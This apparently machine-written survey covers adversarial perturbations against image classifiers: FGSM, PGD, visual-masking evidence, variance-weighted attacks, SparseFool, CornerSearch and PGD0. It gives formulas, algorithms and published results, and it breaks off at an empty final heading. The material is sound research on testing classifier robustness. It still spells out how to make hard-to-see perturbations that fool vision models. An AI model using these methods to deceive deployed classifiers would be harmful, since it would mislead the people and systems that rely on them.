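# Adversarial perturbations weighted by local image structure

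## Background: measuring a perturbation and seeing one

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too faint for people to notice could change a neural network's prediction, and that the altered images often fooled other networks with different layers or training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that leads the model to a wrong output.

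The usual measures of a perturbation's size treat all pixels alike, although a change of five grey levels can be visible in a clear sky but invisible in gravel. Since 2018, a series of attacks has tried to use this difference. Each computes a structure map from the image, an array that gives how much the attacker may change each pixel or how heavily a change to it is penalized.

### Kinds of attack

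An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack has to make it output a class the attacker chose beforehand. Luo, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) that targeted attacks are harder.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The most restricted version is the hard-label setting, where the model returns only its top class. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021) argue in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* that structure maps matter most in this setting, because an attacker with a limited number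 of queries ends up with a fairly large perturbation and must choose where in the image to put it.

An attack's success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that it turns into errors, and a model's robust accuracy is the percentage of images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### Three sizes of a perturbation

The table gives three perturbations of a four-pixel grey image and their sizes. The image's pixel values are 120, 120, 40 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. L0 is the number of changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and L-infinity is the largest single change.

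| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| +6, +8, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| +5, +5, +5, +5 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

All three perturbations have the same L2 norm. An attacker who wants a small L0 norm, as in a sparse attack, would pick the first, and one who wants a small L-infinity norm would pick the last. None of these norms depends on the image, and shuffling the changes among the pixels would leave every entry in the table the same.

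### The two standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, the error that training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value, and the attack uses only the sign of each entry. It raises or lowers each value by ε, whichever increases the loss, then clips the result to the valid pixel range. For a targeted attack, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the same formula with the chosen label in place of y and a minus sign in place of the plus.

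Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is still ε, however large n is. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and their tests supported this. With ε = 0.1 on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 87.15%.

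One reason given for preferring L-infinity is that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react if every pixel changes by less than that. This is a good argument for changes below the precision of the file, but it offers little support for using L-infinity with larger changes, which most attacks make. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, which *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes as an assumption that attack strength is the same in every dimension. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

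Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π projects the image back into the permitted region. For an L-infinity limit, that region is a cube around the original image (its "ball"), and Π moves any pixel value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128.

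Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the cube around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

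That network had gone through adversarial training, in which the trainer repeatedly attacks the model and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Formally, the trainer looks for parameters that minimize the loss under the worst perturbation in the permitted region.

Image structure can be used to define the region of permitted perturbations. Mądry and colleagues wanted this region to capture perceptual similarity. They used the L-infinity cube and called richer notions of similarity an important direction for later research.

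### Why equal changes are not equally visible

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern. Vision scientists call this masking, and the attack literature cites the experiment in *Contrast masking in human vision* (Legge and Foley, 1980) as evidence for it. Three observers viewed gratings, which are soft vertical stripes of light and dark, on a screen. Each trial had two 200-millisecond exposures. Both contained a masking grating, one also contained a second grating (the signal), and the observer had to pick the exposure with the signal. Three correct answers in a row lowered the signal's contrast and one error raised it, so the contrast settled near the level at which observers were right about 79% of the time. Legge and Foley repeated this for eleven masker contrasts, from 0.05% to 51.2%, and for seven stripe widths.

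Without a masker, observers detected a wide grating at a contrast of about 0.3%. With maskers of 3.2% contrast or more, the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the masker's contrast to the power 0.62, so doubling the masker's contrast made the threshold about one and a half times as high. Masking was strongest when the two gratings had stripes of the same width. Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) put masked thresholds at up to five to ten times the unmasked ones.

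Faint maskers made the signal easier to detect. A masker with 0.4% contrast and the same stripe width as the signal made detection about two and a half times easier, so a little texture does not always hide a change that resembles it.

Luo and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that people are more sensitive to changes in regions of low variance. The direction is right, but it is an extrapolation, since Legge and Foley varied the contrast of gratings and never tested photographs or pixel variance. What the attacks compute is the local standard deviation, the spread of pixel values in a small window, usually three pixels wide:

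SD(xᵢ) = √( Σ (xₖ − μ)² / n² )

The sum runs over the n × n pixels of the window around pixel i, and μ is their mean. A window of nine pixels at 100 has a local standard deviation of 0. A checkerboard of five pixels at 80 and four at 125 has the same mean and a local standard deviation of about 22.4. Changing one pixel in the flat window from 100 to 109 raises its local standard deviation to 2.8, although the window still looks almost flat.

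Some vision research is closer to this quantity. Legge (1981), in *A power law for contrast discrimination*, noted that the threshold for seeing a grating in visual noise rises in direct proportion to the noise's root-mean-square contrast (the standard deviation of its luminance divided by the mean). He added that the limits on seeing a grating in noise may differ from the limits on telling two contrasts apart. Watson (1997), in *Entropy Masking*, likewise described research on contrast masking and noise masking as separate traditions with little contact between them.

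*Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, by Winkler and Süsstrunk, provides the most direct evidence for a variance map. They showed 13 observers two copies of a grey photograph, one with a patch of noise added near the centre, and asked which copy had the noise. The observers reported that they looked for the spot where noise was easiest to see. Winkler and Süsstrunk therefore predicted the visibility threshold from the lowest local standard deviation in the noisy region. For white noise, the logarithm of this value had a 95% correlation with the logarithm of the noise level at threshold.

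In that study, the best predictions came from windows of 9 × 9 pixels and above, larger than the 3 × 3 windows that Luo and colleagues use, though the right size in pixels depends on the screen and the viewing distance. The tolerated noise also grew more slowly than the local standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation allowed about 1.7 times as much white noise, so a map that allows change in direct proportion to it may allow too much change in busy regions. If people search for the spot where a perturbation is easiest to see, hiding most of it well helps little when the rest lies on a smooth patch. The study had few images with very strong texture and none in colour, so it provides little support for the extremes of any map.

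Standard deviation also doesn't distinguish regular patterns from random ones. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) compares a pattern of regular oblique bars with a patch of random noise. The bars have higher contrast but mask less because, according to the survey, the eye easily predicts a regular pattern.

The smallest visible change depends on the brightness of the background, even where there is no pattern, an effect called luminance adaptation. Experiments on uniform backgrounds measured how far a region had to differ from its surroundings before people saw it. In a demonstration by Wu and colleagues, a patch on a black background is invisible when it is brighter by 5 levels out of 255, hardly visible at 15 even to someone staring at it, and easy for most people to see at 30. According to Weber's law, the threshold is a constant fraction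 of the background's brightness. This holds reasonably well in the lighter half of the scale, but the fraction is larger in the dark. The resulting threshold curve is high at black, falls to about 3 levels at mid-grey and climbs slowly to about 6 at white. Vision models combine this curve with masking to produce a just-noticeable-difference (JND) map, which estimates the smallest visible change at each pixel. Attacks have used such maps since 2020.

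Colour adds a further quantity, saturation, or purity of colour:

saturation = 1 − min(R, G, B) / max(R, G, B)

A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 has a saturation of 0.75. A grey pixel at 100 in all three channels has a saturation of 0, and still has 0 if all three rise by 20. If only red rises by 20, saturation goes to 0.17 and the grey takes on a tint. (A pixel at the end of its range, at 0 or 255, is clipped, which is a different matter.)

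### Scores for similarity

Three scores recur in the experiments.

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change, in decibels; higher means less noise.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the means, the spreads and the covariance of the pixel values in two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.
- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the internal responses of a trained neural network to the two images; lower means more alike.

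PSNR is L2 on another scale, so it can't distinguish perturbations of equal L2 size either. All three perturbations in the table above have a PSNR of 34.2 decibels. Wu and colleagues print two noisy copies of one scene, both at 26.84 decibels. The noise is plain to see in the copy where it is spread evenly, and almost invisible in the copy where it follows a JND map. SSIM can distinguish images that the norms cannot. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows two altered versions of a handwritten 3 with nearly equal L2 sizes (2.69 and 2.67) and L-infinity sizes (1.0 and 0.99). One is nearly unrecognizable and has an SSIM of 0.39; the other is easy to read and has an SSIM of 0.58. Quan and colleagues recommend looking at PSNR and SSIM together, since PSNR measures overall noise power and SSIM measures its local consistency.

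### Four uses of a structure map

An attacker who knows where changes are hard to see must still decide how to use that knowledge. Suppose the structure map assigns an allowance of 1 to a pixel on a bare wall and 4 to a pixel in a hedge. Changing the wall pixel by one level adds 3 to the loss, and changing the hedge pixel by one level adds 1. The attacker must raise the loss by 12 to change the classifier's answer.

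The map can serve as a *penalty*. The attacker adds up the changes, each weighted by how visible it is, and keeps the total low. If the weight is one divided by the allowance, a change of four levels on the wall adds 4 to the total and a change of twelve levels in the hedge adds 3, so the larger change is penalized less. Luo and colleagues compute their distance this way, and Quan and colleagues use a squared version. A single pixel can still change a lot, as long as the total stays low.

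When the map is used as a *per-pixel bound*, no pixel may change by more than its allowance times a common factor κ. PGD needs only a small modification, because the cube becomes a box with a different width for each pixel. In the example, κ = 1 permits a change of one level on the wall and four in the hedge. This adds at most 7 to the loss, and the attack fails until κ reaches about 1.7. Croce and Hein's σ-PGD, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses such bounds, taken from a map that also protects colour saturation. Lowering κ made the changes harder to see but reduced the success rate.

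The attacker uses a *ranking* to decide which pixels to change first. Each pixel's score is its gradient multiplied by its allowance, which gives 3 for the wall and 4 for the hedge. The attacker moves the top-ranked pixels by a small fixed step, then ranks the pixels again. Luo and colleagues use this method with their measure of perturbation size, changing 20 pixels at a time.

Last, the attacker can run an ordinary attack and then use the map as a *multiplier*, rescaling the finished noise pixel by pixel. *AdvJND* (2020) does this by computing FGSM noise and JND coefficients separately and then combining them. This scheme is the easiest of the four to add to an existing attack, but the rescaling ignores the gradient. FGSM with ε = 3 moves both pixels by 3 levels and raises the loss by exactly the 12 that the attacker needs. Multiplying that noise by the allowances, divided by their average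 to keep the total change the same, moves the wall pixel by 1.2 levels and the hedge pixel by 4.8. The loss then rises by only 8.4, which is too little to make the classifier wrong.

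## 2018: charging more for changes in smooth regions

Luo and colleagues' attack uses a structure map meant to keep the altered image looking like the original. It also uses a new objective, meant to make the classifier still output the attacker's chosen class after someone compresses or blurs the file.

### The price of a change

Luo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a cluttered desk and a black bag on the floor. They changed ten pixels by the same amount, once on the desk and once on the bag. The changes are hard to find on the desk and easy to see on the bag.

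To turn this into a price, they take the local standard deviation of each pixel in a 3 × 3 window and invert it. They call the result the pixel's sensitivity:

Sen(xᵢ) = 1 / SD(xᵢ)

The distance between the original image X and the altered image X* is the sum of all changes, each multiplied by its pixel's sensitivity:

D(X*, X) = Σ δᵢ · Sen(xᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel i, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of 0.05 has a penalty of 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 where the local standard deviation is 0.2, and 2.5 where it is 0.02. The attacker can therefore make ten such changes in the rough area for the same total penalty as one in the smooth area.

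Because the price is proportional to the change, moving one pixel by 0.5 costs as much as moving ten equally sensitive pixels by 0.05.

### Widening the probability gap

The attack is targeted, and the classifier outputs a probability for every class. An attacker could simply raise the probability of the target class, Pₜ. Luo and colleagues instead maximize its lead over the strongest rival:

Gap(X*) = Pₜ − max Pᵢ, for i ≠ t

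They show why with two altered copies of one picture. The classifier labels both as a ship with probability 0.6, but its second choice, dog, has a probability of 0.12 for one copy and 0.34 for the other. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the classifier still labels the copy with the wider gap as a ship (0.50 against 0.28) but labels the other as a dog (0.52 against 0.36).

The maximum in this formula has no gradient where two classes tie, so they replace it with a smooth approximation:

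max(x, y) ≈ log(eᵏˣ + eᵏʸ) / k

For x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, the correct answer is 0.2. With k = 1 the formula gives 0.84, because the two exponentials are nearly equal and both contribute. With k = 100 one exponential is about 22,000 times the other, and the result is 0.2000005.

The attacker's task is then to make the smoothed gap as large as possible while D stays within a limit, D_max.

### The greedy algorithm

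Finding the best set of pixels to change at each step would take too long. Choosing 10 pixels out of 100 already allows about 17 trillion combinations. Luo and colleagues therefore score each pixel separately, with a quantity they call perturbation priority:

Priority(xᵢ) = ∇ᵢ Gap(X*) / Sen(xᵢ)

Dividing by the sensitivity is the same as multiplying by the local standard deviation, which takes the place of the allowance in the earlier example of the wall and the hedge. A pixel's priority is the gap gained per unit of distance spent on it. The algorithm then runs in rounds:

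1. Compute the priority of every pixel.
2. Sort the pixels and select the m with the highest priority.
3. Change each selected pixel by a small fixed amount δ.
4. Recompute D from the total change to each pixel so far.
5. Start another round if D is still below D_max.

In the experiments, m is 20 and δ is 0.01. If all the selected pixels have a standard deviation of 0.1, each round adds 2 to the weighted total, so a limit of 70 allows 35 rounds. If the standard deviation is 0.02, each round adds 10, and the same limit allows only 7 rounds. After the classifier first outputs the target class, the loop uses what remains of the limit to widen the gap.

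The description has no rule for darkening a pixel, so the programmer has to decide whether to allow it. A pixel where darkening would help most has a strongly negative gradient and therefore ranks last. If a program allows negative changes, the distance needs absolute values, or a rise in one pixel will cancel a fall in another. Wei and Liu (2020) added absolute values when they reused the distance in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*.

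The preprint's algorithm also ends each round by replacing the original image with the altered one, a line that Luo and colleagues dropped from the conference version. If the program recomputes the standard deviations from the altered image, each change to a flat patch would add variance there and lower the penalty for the next change.

### How visible the changes were

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained an eight-layer network on each, with accuracies of 84.21% and 99.18% respectively. They attacked all 10,000 test images in each set and assigned each image a random target class. For this test, they stopped each attack as soon as the classifier output the target class.

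Luo and colleagues compared three earlier attacks. L-BFGS, named after its optimization routine, searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. Iterative FGSM repeats small FGSM steps under an L-infinity limit. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) is a sparse attack that moves a few influential pixels to their extreme values. The table gives the average distance D they reported that each attack needed.

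| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| L-BFGS | 58.23 | 69.12 |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.23 | 78.23 |
| JSMA | 80.34 | 92.25 |

After giving these figures, they write that the distances are larger on MNIST because of its large uniform backgrounds. Either the labels or the explanation must be wrong, though the attacks rank in the same order on both sets.

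The low score of their own attack is weak evidence, since theirs is the only one of the four attacks designed to keep this distance small. They also argue that the order matches what people see, with JSMA the most visible. Their evidence is a figure with eight sample images, which they judged themselves.

Wei and Liu's measurements fit that argument less well. They used the same distance, with a small correction, to compare attacks on ImageNet photographs, including the L0 and L2 attacks from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the sparse L0 attack scored 59.5 and the L2 attack 120.5. By this measure the sparse attack is less visible, although its perturbation was more than twice as large on their L2-based scale. A distance that adds no extra penalty for large single changes can easily produce such a result.

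In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked sixty people to compare CIFAR-10 images with altered versions. Participants had five seconds to score each difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The altered versions came from Luo and colleagues' variance-weighted attack, an attack that changes single pixels without regard to visibility, and Liu and colleagues' own method. Liu and colleagues' method scored best in every class, with the variance-weighted attack usually second and the single-pixel attack usually last. It is unclear how faithfully they reproduced the variance-weighted attack, because they describe it as black-box and the original needs gradients.

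### Survival after compression, blur and noise

Luo and colleagues tested robustness with the same limit, D_max = 70, for every attack, and reported results only for CIFAR-10. They transformed the altered images that had fooled the classifier and counted how many it still assigned the target label. After JPEG compression, it did so for 76% of the images from their own attack and 52.3% of those from FGSM. Their attack also ranked first after Gaussian blur and after changes in contrast and brightness. They name resizing as a threat to adversarial examples but did not test it.

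They also added random noise at five strengths. The first column gives the noise's standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1, so the noise in the last row is very heavy.

| Noise | Luo and colleagues | JSMA | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.25% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 68.5% | 55.12% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
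| 0.25 | 62% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

JSMA, the most visible attack in the earlier test, comes second here. Luo and colleagues say this is because a few large changes withstand noise better than FGSM's many small ones.

The common limit favours their attack. In the earlier test it needed a distance of about 45 to 52 to succeed, so at a limit of 70 it has roughly 20 units left for widening the gap. The average JSMA attack needed at least 80 and would not succeed within the limit. Since the percentages count only successful attacks, JSMA's figures probably come from the easier images. Luo and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded within the limit. They also didn't test the gap objective and the sensitivity weights separately, so we can't tell from the results how much the structure map contributed to robustness. The gap objective seems the more likely cause of the robustness,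 because it was designed for that purpose.

### Flat regions, edges and the choice of limit

In a flat window the standard deviation is 0 and its inverse is undefined. Luo and colleagues give no rule for this case, although much of every MNIST image is uniform background. The ranking still works if the program multiplies by the standard deviation, because flat pixels then get a priority of 0 and the attacker doesn't change them. But FGSM changes background pixels too, which should make its distance infinite. The reported average is finite, so their code presumably contained a correction that they don't describe.

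Nearly flat windows also cause problems. If eight pixels are equal and the ninth differs by a single grey level out of 255, the standard deviation is about 0.0012 and the sensitivity about 811. One change of 0.01 then adds 8.1 to the total, more than a tenth of the limit of 70, compared with 0.05 where the standard deviation is 0.2. A few pixels in a clear sky can therefore make up most of the total.

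Later papers that used the distance fixed this in different ways. Wei and Liu set the sensitivity to 1 wherever the standard deviation is 1 or less. This makes sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255, since on a scale from 0 to 1 the rule would give every pixel the same weight. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), which reuses the distance for an attack confined to a small patch, adds a small constant to the denominator. The choice of constant then determines the maximum weight given to a change in a smooth region such as a blank wall.

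The opposite error occurs at sharp edges. A window on the border between a dark wall at 0.2 and a bright one at 0.8, with one column of pixels on the dark side and two on the bright side, has a standard deviation of 0.28. This is higher than that of the rough area in the first example, so a change of 0.05 gets a penalty of only 0.18, even though a stray dot on a clean straight line is easy to notice. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish such a line from gravel. On MNIST, the borders of the pen strokes are almost the only places with any variance, so an attacker who follows the ranking changes pixels there. The σ-map in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* deals with horizontal and vertical edges by using the smaller of the standard deviations in those two directions.

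Liu and colleagues object that the distance also doesn't account for colour channel or background brightness. People see changes in green most easily and changes in blue least easily, but the distance weights both equally when the standard deviation is the same.

Luo and colleagues leave the user to set the limit D_max by looking at the images. They chose 70 because changes with smaller distances did not seem to attract much attention, but they describe no procedure for checking this. The value can't carry over to larger images because D is a sum over pixels. The same noise on the same kind of texture gives a D 49 times as large in a 224 × 224 image as in a 32 × 32 one.

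### Reuse against capsule networks

*CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a black-box setting. Its main target was a capsule network, whose units are small groups of neurons that together encode a feature and its position or orientation. The network classified 32 × 32 pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 classes.

The attacker sees the output probabilities but has no gradients. In each round, the program selects the 100 pixels with the highest standard deviation in each colour channel. It tries adding and subtracting a small amount at each pixel and records how the gap changes. It scores each change by multiplying the improvement by the standard deviation, then alters the 20 best-scoring values by a tenth of the image's maximum. Testing subtraction as well as addition provides the missing rule for darkening a pixel.

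Marchisio and colleagues tested two images, with distance limits of 520 for the first, a 120 km/h speed-limit sign, and 250 for the second. When the attack on the sign targeted the second most likely class, the capsule network gave the wrong answer after 13 rounds, at a distance of 434. When it targeted the fifth most likely class, it reached the limit after 12 rounds without success. On the second image, the attack reached the limit after 5 rounds and needed 21 to succeed, by which time the noise was plainly visible. A nine-layer conventional network withstood the attack on both images up to the limit. A five-layer one, tested only on the speed-limit sign, gave the wrong answer after 6 rounds, well within the limit.

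They conclude that the capsule network is slightly more vulnerable than the nine-layer network and less vulnerable than the five-layer one. Two images are too few to establish this ranking, and the target classes differed between the networks. The capsule network also initially gave the correct speed limit a probability of only 0.037, compared with 0.976 for the nine-layer network, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

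This attack also may not have used local structure at all. The printed formula computes each pixel's standard deviation over an area of M × N pixels, and in the experiment M and N are both 32, which covers the whole image. Every pixel in a channel would then have almost the same standard deviation. The formula also leaves out the pixel's own deviation from the mean, so pixels of average brightness would get the highest values, whether they lay in texture or on a smooth patch. The code may have used a smaller area.

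In the same year the team applied the method to MNIST digits and a spiking network, which passes information in discrete pulses. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, found that the altered digits looked unchanged but did not always fool the network. They add that the tolerable distance varies between data sets and even between images, because it depends on resolution and on the contrast between neighbouring pixels.

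## 2018 to 2021: few pixels and small changes at once

Luo and colleagues limit a weighted sum over the whole image, which caps neither the number of changed pixels nor the size of any one change. Three attacks published between 2018 and 2021 cap the size of each change directly and change few pixels. None of them needs a structure map, but all three can use one to set a separate bound for each pixel value.

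### What each constraint leaves out

An attacker who minimizes only L0 gains nothing by keeping changes small, so pushes each chosen pixel to an extreme. In a photograph in Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, a pure L0 attack changed just 0.04% of the pixels, but they are plainly visible as specks of the wrong colour. Croce and Hein compare such attacks to failed pixels or dirt on a windscreen.

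Attacks such as FGSM alter nearly every pixel under an L-infinity limit, because the limit restricts only how much each pixel changes. Croce and Hein consider this an unrealistic model of how an image could change in practice.

Under the combined model, the attacker can change at most k pixels and can shift each colour value by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.40 has to stay between 0.35 and 0.45. Each changed pixel contributes less to the wrong answer, so the attacker needs more of them. In the same photograph, an attack with both constraints changed 2.7% of the pixels, almost 70 times as many as the pure L0 attack.

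### SparseFool

Finding the smallest set of pixels that fools a classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) instead minimizes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

A small example shows why this produces few changes. Suppose the attacker must raise a wrong class's score by 120 and can change four pixels, which add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score per grey level of change. The smallest perturbation in L2 changes all four, by 16, 12, 8 and 4 levels respectively. The smallest in L1 changes only the first pixel, by 30 levels, because each level of change there raises the score the most.

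A pixel may not have 30 levels left before it reaches the end of its range. Modas and colleagues first tried an L1 version of DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to its nearest decision boundary. It fooled a network on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but with values outside the valid range. After clipping, only 13% of the images still fooled the network. SparseFool therefore applies the limits during the search:

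1. Run ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one.
2. Treat the boundary as flat at that point and compute its normal, which gives the weight of each pixel value.
3. Move the value with the largest weight just far enough to reach the flat boundary, and clip it to its limits.
4. If the image still falls short, set that value aside and move the one with the next largest weight.
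5. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed when the image reaches the flat boundary, start again from the new image.

The last step is necessary because real boundaries curve. A parameter λ lets the user aim beyond the boundary, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

On a CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool, with its L1 shortcut, changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels and took 0.34 seconds per image. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that Modas and colleagues ran with a growing number of pixels, changed 0.15% but took 103 seconds, about 300 times as long. On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks on every image, changing a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 succeeded on 10 to 18% of images.

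L1 is only a substitute for counting changed pixels, which L0 does directly. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks with almost the same L1-type limit and found that they differed in L0 on most models, so sparsity depends on the optimization method as well as the norm.

Modas and colleagues make the changes less visible by narrowing the limits to ±δ around each original value. In the four-pixel example, any δ of 30 or more leaves the solution at one pixel. With δ = 25, the first pixel reaches its limit of 25 levels and the second changes by about 7. With δ = 12, the attacker must change all four pixels by the full 12 levels. In their test on 100 ImageNet photographs, the share of changed pixels also fell as δ grew, then stayed almost constant above about 25 levels out of 255. The attack fooled the network on every image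 at every δ they tried.

### CornerSearch

SparseFool needs gradients, whereas Croce and Hein's CornerSearch is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's score for each class. CornerSearch also directly minimizes the number of pixels it changes.

The attack begins by changing one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it tries the eight colours at the corners of the RGB cube, where red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this step produces 8,192 test images. The attack stops if any of them fools the classifier.

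Otherwise CornerSearch ranks the one-pixel changes. For a wrong class r and the current class c, it sorts them by fᵣ − f꜀, the difference between the two scores after the change. It makes one such list for every wrong class and another for whichever wrong class scores highest. It then combines changes from the top N entries of a list, drawing the entry at position i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

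For N = 100, the first entry has a probability of 1.99% and the last 0.01%, and the top half of the list gets 75% of the draws. The formula is equivalent to picking two positions at random and keeping the better one. CornerSearch draws k changes, applies them together and tests the result. It starts at k = 2 and tries 1,000 combinations per list, then raises k by one and repeats until a combination works or k reaches a maximum.

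A greedy attack would instead keep the best pixel, then test every remaining change again before adding the next one. That takes many more tests, and a poor early choice stays in the image. The random combinations don't depend on one another, so the classifier can process them in large batches. However, the lists describe each pixel separately, and two changes that are strong on their own may add little to each other.

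Adding an L-infinity bound changes only the eight test colours, which become the corners of a small cube that extends ε either way from the pixel's own colour. Greyscale images need two test values instead of eight.

In 2019, Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with their own reimplementation of SparseFool, without limiting the size of the changes. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes.

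| | CornerSearch | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: median changed pixels | 2 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 99.56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10: time per image | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Restricted ImageNet: median changed pixels | 50 | 101 |
| Restricted ImageNet: success rate | 93.26% | 100% |
| Restricted ImageNet: time per image | 953 s | 17 s |

CornerSearch took about 55 times as long on the larger images, because both the number of tests and the time per test grow with image size.

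The Restricted ImageNet figures come from 89 photographs, and CornerSearch failed on six of them within its limit of 1,000 pixels. The mean was 106.7 pixels for CornerSearch and 143.2 for SparseFool. If CornerSearch's mean covers only successes, as it appears to, counting each failure as 1,000 pixels raises it to about 167. The median hardly changes when the failures are included, so CornerSearch still changed fewer pixels than SparseFool on a typical image, but not clearly fewer on average.

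### Projecting onto both constraints

Croce and Hein also wanted a fast white-box attack, so they adapted PGD to the combined model. The projection now has to take any image y to the nearest one that differs from the original x in at most k pixels and has each value between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For the combined model,

l = max(0, x − ε) and u = min(1, x + ε)

Limits of 0 and 1 give the pure L0 model.

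Consider one pixel i. If it may change, the best permitted value in each colour channel j is the proposed one, clipped to the limits:

z*ᵢⱼ = max(lᵢⱼ, min(yᵢⱼ, uᵢⱼ))

If it may not change, it returns to xᵢⱼ. Allowing the change reduces the squared distance to y by

φᵢ = Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − z*ᵢⱼ)²

We can call this the pixel's gain. The total squared distance is the squared distance from y to the original image minus the gains of the pixels that change. The first term doesn't depend on which pixels the attacker picks, so the best choice is the k pixels with the largest gains. Clipping and one sort therefore give the exact projection, even though the permitted set isn't convex, which usually makes projection hard.

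The table applies this to three grey pixels with ε = 0.05.

| Original | Proposed | Clipped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.0156 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0016 |

With k = 1, the second pixel changes and the others return to their original values. The first pixel has the largest proposed change, but it is already nearly white and can brighten by only 0.02.

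PGD0 alternates this projection with gradient steps. Each step uses the gradient divided by its L1 norm, whereas L-infinity PGD uses only the gradient's signs. Starting from an unaltered image, a step based on signs would make equally large changes everywhere, leaving the projection little basis for choosing among pixels.

PGD0 took 0.19 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 13 seconds on ImageNet. Those times are for a single pixel limit k, so an attacker looking for the smallest k has to run it repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, PGD0 did almost as well as CornerSearch. On Restricted ImageNet, with 100 pixels allowed, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%.

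### One bound for sky and foliage

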